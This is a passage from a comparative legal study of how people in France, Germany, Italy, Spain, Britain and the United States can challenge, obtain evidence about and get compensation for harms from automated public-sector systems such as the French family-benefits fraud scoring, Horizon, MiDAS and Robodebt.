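Claimants normally have two months from an act's publication to bring this action, but the fund had introduced scoring years earlier without publishing a decision. The claimants therefore relied on documents that revealed the decision, and asked the fund's director to repeal it. An authority must repeal an unlawful regulation on request, however old it is, and two months of silence generally count as a refusal. The director did not answer, so the request counted as refused on 16 September 2024. Fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International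 France, a social workers' association and a lawyers' union, asked the Conseil d'État on 15 October to annul the refusal (case no. 498440).

Ten more organisations, including the CGT trade union and the German group AlgorithmWatch, filed a supporting brief in November 2025 and announced it the following January. Procedurally, they are interveners who back the existing claim, although ENAR, one of the ten, calls them new plaintiffs.

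French judges have long accepted such claimants. In *Casanova* (1901), the Conseil d'État let a taxpayer in a Corsican town challenge the council's decision to pay a doctor. In 1906 it heard a case from a Bordeaux residents' association that wanted its tram service restored, although the association lost. An association needs only an interest that matches the purpose stated in its statutes, and it can file an annulment action without a lawyer.

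### What the claimants argue

The claimants' main arguments are that the scoring is disproportionate, breaches Article 22 of the GDPR and discriminates indirectly. If these fail, they argue that the scoring discriminates directly and, if that also fails, that it has no legal basis.

On Article 22, the fund replies that inspectors, not software, decide whom to check. It submitted a table in which 37% of households with scores above 0.9 had not been checked within 12 months. In *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, uses the same table against the fund. Inspectors checked 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 54%, 60% and 63% in the next three bands. The fund's ethics committee gave him better evidence in November 2025. Its minutes, which he quotes in *Mémoire en observations*, record that inspectors see files in descending order of score and check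 almost all of the top 1%. In the minutes that CNAF (2025) published, the committee also warned of a real risk that the score would count as an automated decision, even with a person involved. After *SCHUFA*, that warning looks justified for the highest scores.

The fund also argues that a check has no significant effect because the recipient only has to answer the inspector's questions. But an inspector can visit the home, read any document there and question neighbours, and the claimants' evidence mentions toothbrushes being counted in a bathroom.

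The claimants' next argument depends on two meanings of "decision". French law permits full automation of individual administrative decisions. The claimants say that a score is a decision under EU law but not an administrative decision under French law, so the permission does not cover it. Winning on this point might not end scoring permanently, since parliament could extend the permission to scores.

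The proportionality dispute concerns the system's aim. The fund says the system fights fraud, which French law treats as an aim of constitutional importance. The claimants answer that fraud requires intent, whereas the model looks for overpayments, including those caused by honest mistakes. They question variables such as how often someone logged in to the website in the past 18 months, and propose random checks or criteria that staff derive from known fraud schemes. These would intrude less, but the fund could object under the necessity test that they find fewer overpayments. The court would need figures on how many each method finds.

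The discrimination claim rests partly on a study by the fund's own statisticians, who compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all recipients. People on several means-tested benefits were over-represented. The fund now disputes the study's reliability, although the study covered every recipient in 2024. Over-representation does not by itself prove discrimination, because overpayments can be more common when a benefit depends on income that changes from month to month. The fund would still have to justify how heavily it checks these households.

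### A new model in the middle of the lawsuit

In January 2026 the fund replaced the model and published the new one's code, while still defending the secrecy of the old version. Because a reform in March 2025 began to pre-fill recipients' income declarations, the new model combines one score for the months before the reform with another for the months after it. CNAF (2025) explains that each score is weighted by its share of a two-year window, so the first will disappear in March 2027.

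The change could have left the claimants challenging a system that no longer existed. Since a ruling of November 2021, however, a claimant may ask for annulment and, failing that, for repeal on the ground that the act has since become unlawful. Annulment removes an act from the beginning, while repeal ends it only for the future. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh added a request for repeal in early 2026, arguing that the new model over-selects the same groups. This request may not be necessary, because the Conseil d'État held in 2019 that it judges a refusal to repeal a regulation by the rules in force on the date of its decision.

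The court planned to end the exchange of briefs in January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring. They want the judges to refer questions to the Court of Justice, whose answers would bind courts throughout the EU. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled or made a referral by early December.

La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a second lawsuit on 12 November, over several thousand benefit checks a year that inspectors carry out at the request of the police. In an annulment action, a court can strike down the protocols between the agencies but not the statutes that allow them to share data. The group has therefore also asked for a ruling from the Conseil constitutionnel, which can repeal a statute.

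### Who may sue elsewhere

The study considers a program that flags unemployed people as possible fraudsters. In every country, a benefit recipient can contest any later demand for repayment. It is harder to determine whether anyone can challenge the flag or the program before such a demand.

German law makes it difficult to challenge a system in court. Claimants need a right of their own, which Mrs Fritz lacked, and they can normally contest a procedural step, such as the opening of an inquiry, only together with the final decision. But data protection law gives each person rights over their own data, so a recipient could sue over the scoring itself. An association generally cannot sue for the public unless a statute allows it, as in environmental law. Groups such as the GFF therefore look for individuals who can complain in their own names.

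To sue in Italy, a person needs a personal, direct and current interest, but the Council of State confirmed in 2020 that representative associations may defend the shared interests of a group. Spain lets anyone with a right or a legitimate interest sue, including unions and associations whose purpose is at stake. If Spanish judges treated programs as regulations, as Boix Palop proposes, such groups could bring a direct action against a program, but the BOSCO judgment has ruled this out for now.

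In England, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest", which judges usually interpret generously. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sought judicial review of a program that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, and the Home Office withdrew the program before the hearing. The High Court has been stricter with groups that have very broad aims, and in 2022 it held that the Good Law Project, which litigates on many public issues, had no standing to challenge government appointments. Claimants must also act promptly, and within three months at the latest, and get the court's permission to proceed. If they lose, they may have to pay the government's costs.

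American federal courts are stricter and require a claimant to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could claim damages. On that reasoning, a suspended payment is clearly an injury, but a fraud flag that sits unread in a government agency's database is not. An organisation can sue on behalf of injured members, but in 2024 the Court held that an organisation cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose a policy.

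Claimants have the easiest access to court in France and England. Germany restricts access because its administrative courts' role is to protect individual rights, and the United States does so because its constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. The French approach has a practical advantage in challenges to software, because very few people can show how a secret score affected them.

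### Who has to find the facts

Claimants in French courts need not prove everything they allege. If an allegation is serious and the authority's evidence does not refute it, the judge must investigate and can order the authority to produce documents. In *Barel* (1954), the government had barred candidates from the entrance examination for the national school of administration, allegedly because of their communist views. It did not produce the files the Conseil d'État requested, so the judges treated the allegation as established.

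The claimants in the family-benefits case want the judges to use this power to obtain the code and odds ratios of the 2018 model. The fund had refused to release the code, saying it could help fraudsters, and the commission on access to documents had agreed. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the fund then argued that nobody had proved the 2018 model discriminated. If the court accepted both arguments, the system would be almost impossible to challenge.

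Discrimination law reduces this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Under a French statute of 2008, the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then show that objective reasons unrelated to discrimination justify the measure. The fund says that this rule helps only identified victims. The claimants cite *Feryn* (2008), in which a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to fit doors. The Court of Justice applied the shifted burden although no rejected applicant had come forward. In October 2025 the French ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, issued an opinion, not binding on the judges, which concluded that the shift applies to the family-benefits fund and that the fund had not shown the extra checks to be necessary and appropriate.

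German administrative courts must investigate the facts themselves and are not limited to the evidence the parties offer. They can demand the authority's files. If a ministry refuses on secrecy grounds, a special panel of judges reads the material in private and decides whether the refusal is lawful. When a fact remains unclear, the court decides against the side whose case depends on it, so an agency that reclaims money must show the overpayment. The governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace court-led investigation in asylum cases with a rule that the parties must supply the facts. An asylum seeker whose file went through the proposed AI tools would then have to find any mistake the software made without the judge's help.

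In Italy, claimants must offer the evidence available to them, but the judge can order the authority to hand over the rest and may draw conclusions from a refusal. The judge can also order a technical verification (*verificazione*), in which a public body outside the dispute answers specific questions, or appoint an expert if one is indispensable. A university department could, for example, run a ministry's program on invented applicants and report which ones it wrongly rejected.

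English judicial review relies on written statements, with little disclosure and hardly any cross-examination. Public authorities owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to explain fully and frankly how they decided. This works well when the parties disagree about the law but is less useful for finding a defect in software, because an authority cannot disclose what it does not know. In *Bridges*, the police could not say whether the facial recognition software's training data was balanced, because the manufacturer kept the data confidential.

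American litigants have the strongest tool, discovery, which lets each side demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath before trial. But a claimant who only asks a federal court to review an agency's action must usually rely on the record the agency compiled. Discovery matters mainly in constitutional claims, such as those in Houston and Idaho, and it costs far more than most benefit recipients can pay.

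### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The most serious British failure over software evidence happened in criminal and civil trials, not judicial review. The state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the self-employed people who ran the branches liable and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

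Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission recommended dropping it as burdensome and often pointless. English courts then applied the older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant therefore had to produce signs of a fault, but most of the records that could contain them belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

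Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her expert suspected a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but could not obtain enough data to test it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. A group of 555 claimants later sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers, in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute.

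The Ministry of Justice began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence on software in criminal trials. It proposed to leave out of scope material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The distinction is reasonable, since requiring proof that every phone is reliable would bring back the problem that led to the 1999 repeal. But a new rule on the burden of proof would not have been enough to protect Misra, because the Post Office withheld what it knew about Horizon's faults, and a prosecutor who does that can also satisfy a formal test of reliability.

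Germany has a similar presumption for speed cameras. Since 1993 its criminal courts have not needed to re-examine a reading from a standardised method unless there are concrete signs of an error. Drivers had the same problem as Misra, because they needed the data to find those signs. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver may in principle see raw measurement data that the authority holds outside the case file, without first identifying a fault. This lets courts keep the presumption for mass cases while allowing anyone accused to test it. A benefits agency that relies on software to claim overpayments could fairly be required to give the same access to its data.

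### What a court can order

If the family-benefits claimants win, the Conseil d'État can annul the refusal to repeal and order the fund to end the scoring. The judgment would benefit every recipient, including those who did not sue. It would not automatically reopen repayment demands that people failed to contest in time. The judges can also delay the annulment, as they did in 2004, when they left annulled unemployment insurance rules in force for several weeks to avoid disrupting payments.

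French judges can also order repairs to a system. Foreign nationals in France apply for many residence permits on an online platform called ANEF, which did not always let them correct mistakes or add documents. The Conseil d'État's *Public services* (2026) reports that on 5 May 2026, after associations had sued, the court gave the authorities six months to let users report errors, change their information and complete their applications. Mrs Ratatouille, whose form would not let her resubmit, would have wanted such an order. But judges may not redesign public policy. For that reason, the same court refused in 2023 to order a reform of police identity checks, although it accepted that they sometimes discriminate by appearance. The fund could argue that the choice between targeted and random checks is also a question of policy.

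English judges can quash a decision and, since 2022, can delay the quashing or make it apply only to the future. They normally send the matter back to the authority. American courts also set aside an agency's action and send the matter back to the agency. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. Someone who wants to stop a benefits program for everyone now has to bring a class action or ask the court to set the program aside under the Administrative Procedure Act.

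A person disputing a debt to the state usually needs the court to set the correct amount. German tax courts can set it themselves, as they would for Mrs Lupin. In England, the specialist tribunal that hears benefit appeals can replace the department's decision with its own. French judges who hear minimum-income disputes can also set the amount, but a family disputing debts for both minimum income and child benefit must go to two court systems, because ordinary judges hear child-benefit cases. All these courts can correct the amount without annulling the decision, and once they have the right figure, they may never examine why the software got it wrong.

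An authority can also ignore a court order. In Italy, the claimant can then return to the administrative court and ask for a commissioner, often a senior official from another body, to take the decision in the authority's place. The commissioner could assign a teacher to the right school by hand while the ministry repairs its program.

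## Who pays when an automated system harms people?

If Mrs Ratatouille wins in court, she may get her €5,000 bonus a year late. By then she may have borrowed at high interest or closed the restaurant, and overturning the refusal does not compensate her for that. To recover those losses, she has to rely on state liability, the duty of a public body to compensate people it has harmed. France, Germany, Spain and Italy have general liability rules that apply to software as they do to officials. In Britain, Australia and the United States, victims of automated systems have received most of their compensation through group settlements and special schemes.

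### Four models of state liability

A French claimant has to show a fault (*faute de service*), meaning that a public service worked badly, late or not at all. She does not have to identify who made the mistake, which helps when the error could come from a programmer, a supplier or an old database. Since a 1973 ruling of the Conseil d'État, an unlawful decision is in principle a fault in itself. The claimant must still prove that the decision caused her loss, and she gets nothing if the office could lawfully have made the same decision.

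French courts also award compensation without fault in limited cases. They did so after a store of grenades near Paris exploded in 1916 and destroyed neighbouring houses, because the army had exposed the residents to an exceptional risk. They can also compensate people on whom a lawful measure places an abnormal burden, but only if the harm is serious and falls on a few. This second ground would seldom help people harmed by software, because a program that breaks the law already amounts to a fault, and one that lawfully disadvantages thousands affects too many people to qualify.

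In Germany, section 839 of the Civil Code makes officials liable if they intentionally or negligently breach a duty owed to the person harmed, and Article 34 of the Basic Law transfers this liability to the state. Claimants lose their right to compensation if they negligently failed to use a legal remedy that would have averted the loss, so someone who accepted an automated decision without challenging it might receive nothing.

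Negligence is hard to prove when an official relied on a program that had always worked. The German parliament dealt with this in the State Liability Act of 1981, which treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if an authority let the device exercise public power in place of people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the act down in 1982 because the federation had no power to pass it. The federation gained that power in 1994 but has not used it. State law sometimes fills the gap. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a claim under a North Rhine-Westphalian statute that does not require fault, after traffic lights had shown green to crossing streams of traffic at the same time.

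Spain has the broadest rule. Under Article 32 of Law 40/2015, people can claim for any harm that results from the normal or abnormal working of public services, except in cases of force majeure or where the law obliges them to bear the harm. They have one year to claim and need not prove negligence. The second exception matters in practice because Spanish courts have often applied it to decisions that were unlawful but reasonable. A household that BOSCO wrongly refused would have a strong argument against applying it, since the decree left no room for a reasonable mistake, but the household could recover only the lost discount.

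In Italy, a public authority is liable for damages only if it was at fault. The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) applied this rule to the anti-corruption authority, which had imposed a penalty after counting its deadline from the wrong date. The mistake made the penalty unlawful but did not by itself prove fault. For automated decisions, De Bellis reports, claimants must show either a significant programming error or a serious failure to check that the system was working. This gives authorities a reason to test and update their programs regularly, but an authority that does so might owe nothing to someone its program treated unlawfully.

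### The banned football fan

The 2026 study applies these rules to the case of Mr Acab, a heavily tattooed football fan. A predictive program identifies him as a potential hooligan, and he receives a warning. After someone accuses him of assaulting a rival supporter, he immediately receives a temporary ban from sports events.

De Bellis considers the program unlawful throughout the EU. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts, but nobody had verified the accusation against Mr Acab. A discrimination claim would be harder, because equality laws rarely protect people with tattoos.

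The table shows what he would need to get compensation. The French and British rows, and the Spanish rule on distress, are based on those countries' general law.

| Legal system | What he must establish | What he could recover |
|---|---|---|
| France | An unlawful ban that directly caused the harm | Financial loss and distress |
| Germany | A negligent or intentional breach of duty | Financial loss only |
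| Austria | That the program's warning led to the ban | Financial loss only |
| Italy | Serious fault in programming or checking | Financial loss and distress |
| Spain | That the discrimination caused harm | Financial loss and distress |
| Netherlands | Concrete harm closely enough linked to the ban | Depends on the harm shown |
| United Kingdom | A breach of human rights or a recognised civil wrong | Often a modest sum, if any |
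| United States | A violation of his constitutional rights | Financial loss, distress and possibly punitive damages |

In Austria, the police could argue that the accusation, rather than the warning, led an officer to impose the ban. Mr Acab would struggle to rebut this, because he has no direct right to know why the program flagged him, according to the Austrian answer in *Case 7 Discriminatory Predictive Policing AI* (2026).

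In Germany he would get back the price of the tickets he could not use. If he had two at €60 each, few lawyers would take the case for that amount. But he may also be able to claim for distress if flagging him broke data protection rules. A 2016 EU directive on police data entitles people to compensation for non-material damage from unlawful processing. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which implements the directive for federal authorities, does not require fault when the processing is automated.

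English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful decision, and Australian law has a similar gap. In England, a claimant must prove a breach of human rights or a wrong such as negligence or misfeasance in public office (an official's knowing abuse of power). American claimants often rely on constitutional rights, as they did in a case from Michigan.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided without staff involvement whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The state then took the supposed debts, with interest and penalties, from their wages and tax refunds. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud cases had found 93% of the automated decisions wrong.

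Staff had taken some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.

Grant Bauserman collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to every payment and later returned the money. He and others sued for damages over the lack of notice and a hearing.

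The state's highest court first narrowed the case in 2019, when it held that people had to act within six months of the state first taking their property. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), this excluded everyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March 2015. Karl Williams, one of the three named plaintiffs, lost his claim for this reason.

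In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided in July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it breaches the Michigan constitution. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a voluntary obligation. It made exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or where another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Ordinary benefit appeals were not adequate, because the plaintiffs objected to how the state had used the automated system MiDAS to take their property. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors before allowing damages, and concluded that the plaintiffs did not meet it. A few weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had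 made equivalent claims under the federal constitution almost impossible, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

Michigan settled the lawsuit over MiDAS, its automated unemployment insurance system, for $20 million, and a judge approved the agreement on 29 January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each. The agency had initially estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people. The judge called the agreement a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers had been able to represent (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). That description was fair to the lawyers, but the time limit for claims had excluded most of the people MiDAS accused.

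### Robodebt: two settlements

The Federal Court of Australia approved the first Robodebt settlement, worth A$112 million including legal costs, in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the money as interest for certain group members. The government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts.

The Royal Commission then heard evidence that the claimants had not had in 2021, which revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The lawyers appealed against the old settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, an average of about A$3,800 each. The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million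 for legal costs and for running the scheme. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments by March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

News reports often put the cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. Information Age shows that this total includes refunds as well as two settlements, which add up to A$587 million. Most of the total was therefore money or debt relief that people should have had anyway.

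### Horizon: a court settlement and then a public scheme

The 555 people who sued the Post Office over its faulty accounting system settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case, a problem that *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) also describes. The claimants were left with about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each.

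The government later created a scheme for the 492 members of this group who had not been convicted. By 31 July 2026 it had paid them £235 million, an average of about £478,000 each. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) gives these figures and puts the total for all the Horizon schemes at £1,666 million, paid to over 13,300 people. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that the total had passed £1.7 billion by late October. People with quashed convictions can expect at least £600,000.

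Public pressure helped produce these sums. A television drama in January 2024 made the scandal a national issue, and the public inquiry recommended that every scheme apply the same definition of "full and fair" redress. The government accepted this in the Department for Business and Trade's *Response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*. But the largest scheme, which the Post Office itself runs, has often made low first offers. Coast FM's *Investigate miscarriage of justice and quash Post Office Capture convictions, MPs say* reports that MPs who examined the scheme found "stark disparities" between those offers and the final awards.

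Taxpayers have paid the whole cost so far. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, acknowledges a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing by March 2026, according to Asian Trader.

### Did the scandals pay better than the law?

Liability law in France, Germany, Spain and Italy has not produced a comparable sum over an automated system, but the harms also differed in severity. Most of the British money went to people who had to make up false shortfalls generated by Horizon, and other victims went bankrupt or to prison. Mr Acab's harm was that he missed some football matches. All three payouts were agreed by governments, not awarded by courts as damages, after judges, journalists or inquiries had exposed what officials had done.

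Civil-law countries also use special compensation schemes. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued parents for fraud, the Netherlands promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. Tens of thousands qualified, making the scheme comparable to the British one. Australia, Britain and the Netherlands each had a scandal too large for individual lawsuits.

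Continental law is often better for an individual victim whose case gets no publicity. A French claimant has about four years to seek compensation and a German claimant usually three, whereas Michigan allowed six months. Had Robodebt happened in France, a victim could have relied on the unlawful debt as proof of fault and claimed for distress. In Germany, a victim would normally have received nothing for distress, but section 44 of the tenth book of the Social Code would have helped with the debt itself. It requires welfare offices to withdraw unlawful decisions and pay up to four years of wrongly withheld benefits, even if the person missed the deadline to object.

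All these rules depend on people knowing that the system was wrong. The Post Office's own compensation scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 afterwards, as the scandal became widely known. Many of the later claimants had presumably believed for years that the missing money was their own mistake. People who believe that have no reason to sue, in any country. A benefits agency that discovers an error in its program usually has a list of everyone the program charged, so it could identify them without waiting for claims.

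## Are the written rules followed in practice?

People who never learn that software affected their case cannot sue over it or claim compensation. France, Britain and the United States have therefore told agencies to disclose the systems they use, with patchy results. French authorities have largely ignored a duty to publish the rules of their algorithms. British departments were slow to fill a mandatory register. American federal agencies publish long lists, but these do not cover state and local systems such as those in Houston and Michigan. There is hardly any systematic evidence for Germany, Italy and Spain.

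### France: a strict law with few penalties

Besides requiring a notice on individual decisions, French law requires authorities with more than 50 staff to publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind such decisions. Parliament created this duty in 2016. In 2024 the Défenseur des droits reported that several observers doubted it had any effect, and that some called it a dead letter apart from a few exceptions. An authority that ignores the duty faces no penalty. Often nobody in the authority is clearly responsible for it, since the work could fall to the data protection officer, the person who handles requests for documents or the ministry's data administrator.

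People who ask for information directly do little better. In 2023 Ducros and colleagues at the university in Créteil chose 14 algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to a program that estimates the risk of tax fraud, and used their legal rights to ask how each one worked. They received six substantive replies, and five were refusals. The sixth came from Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which sent the source code of a program that decides which emails from job seekers staff should read first. The sample was small and included private companies, so it does not give a failure rate for public authorities. But the researchers knew which articles of law to cite, so an ordinary applicant would probably fare no better.

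They also looked for lawsuits over source code and found only two relevant judgments between June 2022 and August 2024. They had hoped to study the opinions of the commission on access to documents, which people must consult before they sue, but the commission would not release the full set. One of the researchers then complained to the commission about its refusal. In January 2024 it admitted that it had neither the software nor the staff to anonymise its opinions. It gave itself a year to release the older ones but missed that deadline.

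The French government has also struggled to count its own systems. In *Réaliser l'inventaire des algorithmes publics* (2021), the state's digital directorate, DINUM, promised an inventory of public algorithms for 2021–2022. More than three years after that period ended, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by inspectors from three state inspectorates, still recommended that every administration map its AI projects. It cites DINUM's incomplete count of more than 140 AI products, with none in some ministries and 74 in another. The maps are meant mainly to help administrations find existing tools and avoid duplicating them. A benefit recipient would need different information, such as whether a tool affected her file. A map of official projects would also miss the use of unapproved AI tools, which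 the inspectors estimate, from a survey of local government, may involve up to 40% of public employees.

Volunteers keep a separate inventory, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics. Its co-founder Soizic Pénicaud told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 17 March 2026 that it covers 120 systems and that the volunteers could find budget figures for only 14 of them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). She added that the employment service, now called France Travail, could not tell the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, what it had spent on AI in 2023 and 2024. In her experience, agencies often publish least about their most critical systems. The volunteers' total is not comparable with the state's, because they count any software that automates part of an agency's work, including programs far simpler than AI.

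In *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, concluded that the finance ministry, which runs the tax administration, dealt only imperfectly with questions of trust because its staff had shared principles but no binding rules to apply.

Nobody has measured how many decisions carry the required notice. The 163 rulings that Ducros and colleagues studied cover only people who sued, and most recipients never do. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the deputy Paula Forteza asked the health minister in writing how the family benefits fund was applying the rule. An auditor could get a better measure by taking a thousand letters from agencies known to use algorithms and counting how many include the notice, which would cost very little.

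### A pupil with no marks

Authorities' descriptions of their procedures are not reliable evidence of compliance, as a complaint to the Défenseur des droits about school placements illustrates. French education authorities use software called Affelnet to assign pupils to upper secondary schools. On paper, the software only assists an official, who decides with the help of a commission.

In 2021 one girl got none of the schools she had applied for in Affelnet's first round. Her parents, who knew her results, asked for the information behind the decision and found that her file showed a score of zero for school marks. The authority corrected the mistake after they pointed it out. It explained that a zero could mean that a pupil had been absent or exempt, but it produced no evidence that the commission had looked at her case. The ombudsman concluded that software alone had made the decision,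 and suspected that it had made many others the same way.

Someone who looks at the file can easily spot an error like this. The authority had classified the procedure as human, but the legal safeguards for fully automated decisions should have applied. Counting only the decisions that authorities label "automated" would therefore understate the number that are in fact automated. The ombudsman wants the government to set binding criteria for what counts as human intervention.

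### Fifteen years of scores before the code appeared

The French family benefits fund has scored households nationally since about 2011, but it did not publish the source code of a model in current use until January 2026, more than nine years after parliament created the duty to publish. By then, fifteen organisations had taken the fund to court. In the meantime, the commission on access to documents had let applicants see the variables of retired models but not those of the current one.

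The fund justified its secrecy by saying that people who knew the criteria could evade checks. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists the variables in the new model, so readers can judge this argument. The designers left out how often people log in or contact the office, which would have been easy to manipulate. Most of the remaining variables describe facts such as income, work and whether a child over 19 lives at home. A household cannot change these just to lower its score, and lying about them is the fraud that inspectors look for.

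For the period since income forms became pre-filled, the model takes into account how often, and by how much, recipients correct the pre-filled amounts downwards. An honest recipient who has read the code might leave an amount that is too high uncorrected to avoid a check, and would lose money as a result. The fund could find out whether this happens by comparing the number of corrections before and after January 2026.

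The fund also plays down the model's role. According to Cnaf, the model selected fewer than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, but most of those checks were automatic comparisons of data. Among the 2.5 million in which an inspector examined documents or met the recipient, the model selected 6.5%, or roughly 160,000. The fund gives no separate figure for home visits, which are the most intrusive checks.

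### Spain and Italy: evidence from lawsuits

In Spain, Civio asked for the BOSCO code in 2018 and won it in court in September 2025. The judges set no deadline for handing it over, so the wait will be at least seven years. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* reports that the lower courts ordered the foundation to pay €3,500 in costs. It adds that the transparency council had refused the code solely on intellectual property grounds, and that the government raised computer security only after the case had reached court. A citizen who prepares to contest one ground for secrecy can thus face another later.

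The functional description and test cases, which were disclosed early, were the most useful documents because they were enough for Civio to demonstrate BOSCO's mistakes. A duty to publish such documents for every program would be much easier to enforce than a right to request code.

Spanish authorities must already publish the resolution that authorises each automated action, and a 2022 law in the Valencia region requires public bodies to publish a list of the algorithmic systems they use in their procedures. No one appears to have counted how many authorities comply with either rule. BOSCO is the best-documented case because a foundation and its lawyer, Javier de la Cueva, spent years on it.

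Italy's knowability standard has the same problem. The Council of State developed it in cases against the education ministry, and there is no inspector or register to show whether other agencies meet it. Since 2021 the ministry has used a newer program to fill temporary posts from provincial rankings, and teachers whom it passed over have continued to sue. These lawsuits suggest that the ministry learned little from its earlier defeats. They reveal little about agencies such as benefits offices, because applicants there usually can't compare their results with other people's, as a teacher can when a colleague with fewer points gets the job.

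Italy's 2023 code on public contracts requires authorities to list on their websites the automated tools they use in procurement, so an outsider could check knowability in this one field. AGID, the government's digital agency, surveyed central administrations and counted 120 AI projects in results it published in 2025. There is no comparable figure for how many of these administrations could explain a decision to the person it concerns.

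### Germany: few automated decisions, many assistants

The German rule is the easiest to check from outside because section 35a lets software issue a decision alone only where a legal provision permits it, so anyone can look up the permitted uses. Besides the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite provisions in the laws on travel expenses, electrical equipment and batteries. Tax offices work under their own broader rule. The short list does not prove that authorities obey, because an authority that automated a decision without permission would not appear on it. Nobody seems to have looked for such cases.

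Software that advises officials is far more common. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention a federal government list of 79 fields of application for AI, including number plate recognition and chatbots. The migration office has analysed recordings of refugees' speech since 2017 to work out where they come from, and police in some states use software to predict where crimes will happen. Section 35a covers none of this, because an official takes any decision that follows.

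German authorities may therefore comply with the section almost perfectly while software influences a growing share of their work. Data protection law and police law still apply to some of these tools. Override rates, like those from the Polish job centres, would help show how strong that influence is.

### Britain's slow register

The United Kingdom has no statute that requires agencies to publish their algorithms. The government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which a public body describes what a tool does, why the body uses it, what data go in and what role staff play. The government publishes the completed forms online. After a pilot that began in 2021, it made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

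In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government said registration would become mandatory. The register held nine records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, knew of at least 55 automated tools in British public authorities. The government published more records in December, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. Departments have added more since. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of the 87 public bodies that responded had already deployed AI.

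The register's growth after the press coverage suggests that departments had the information but had not given it priority. Some members of the House of Lords wanted to write the standard into law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left it as government policy. A department that does not register a tool breaks no statute, so an affected person cannot challenge the omission in court as a statutory breach. Local councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

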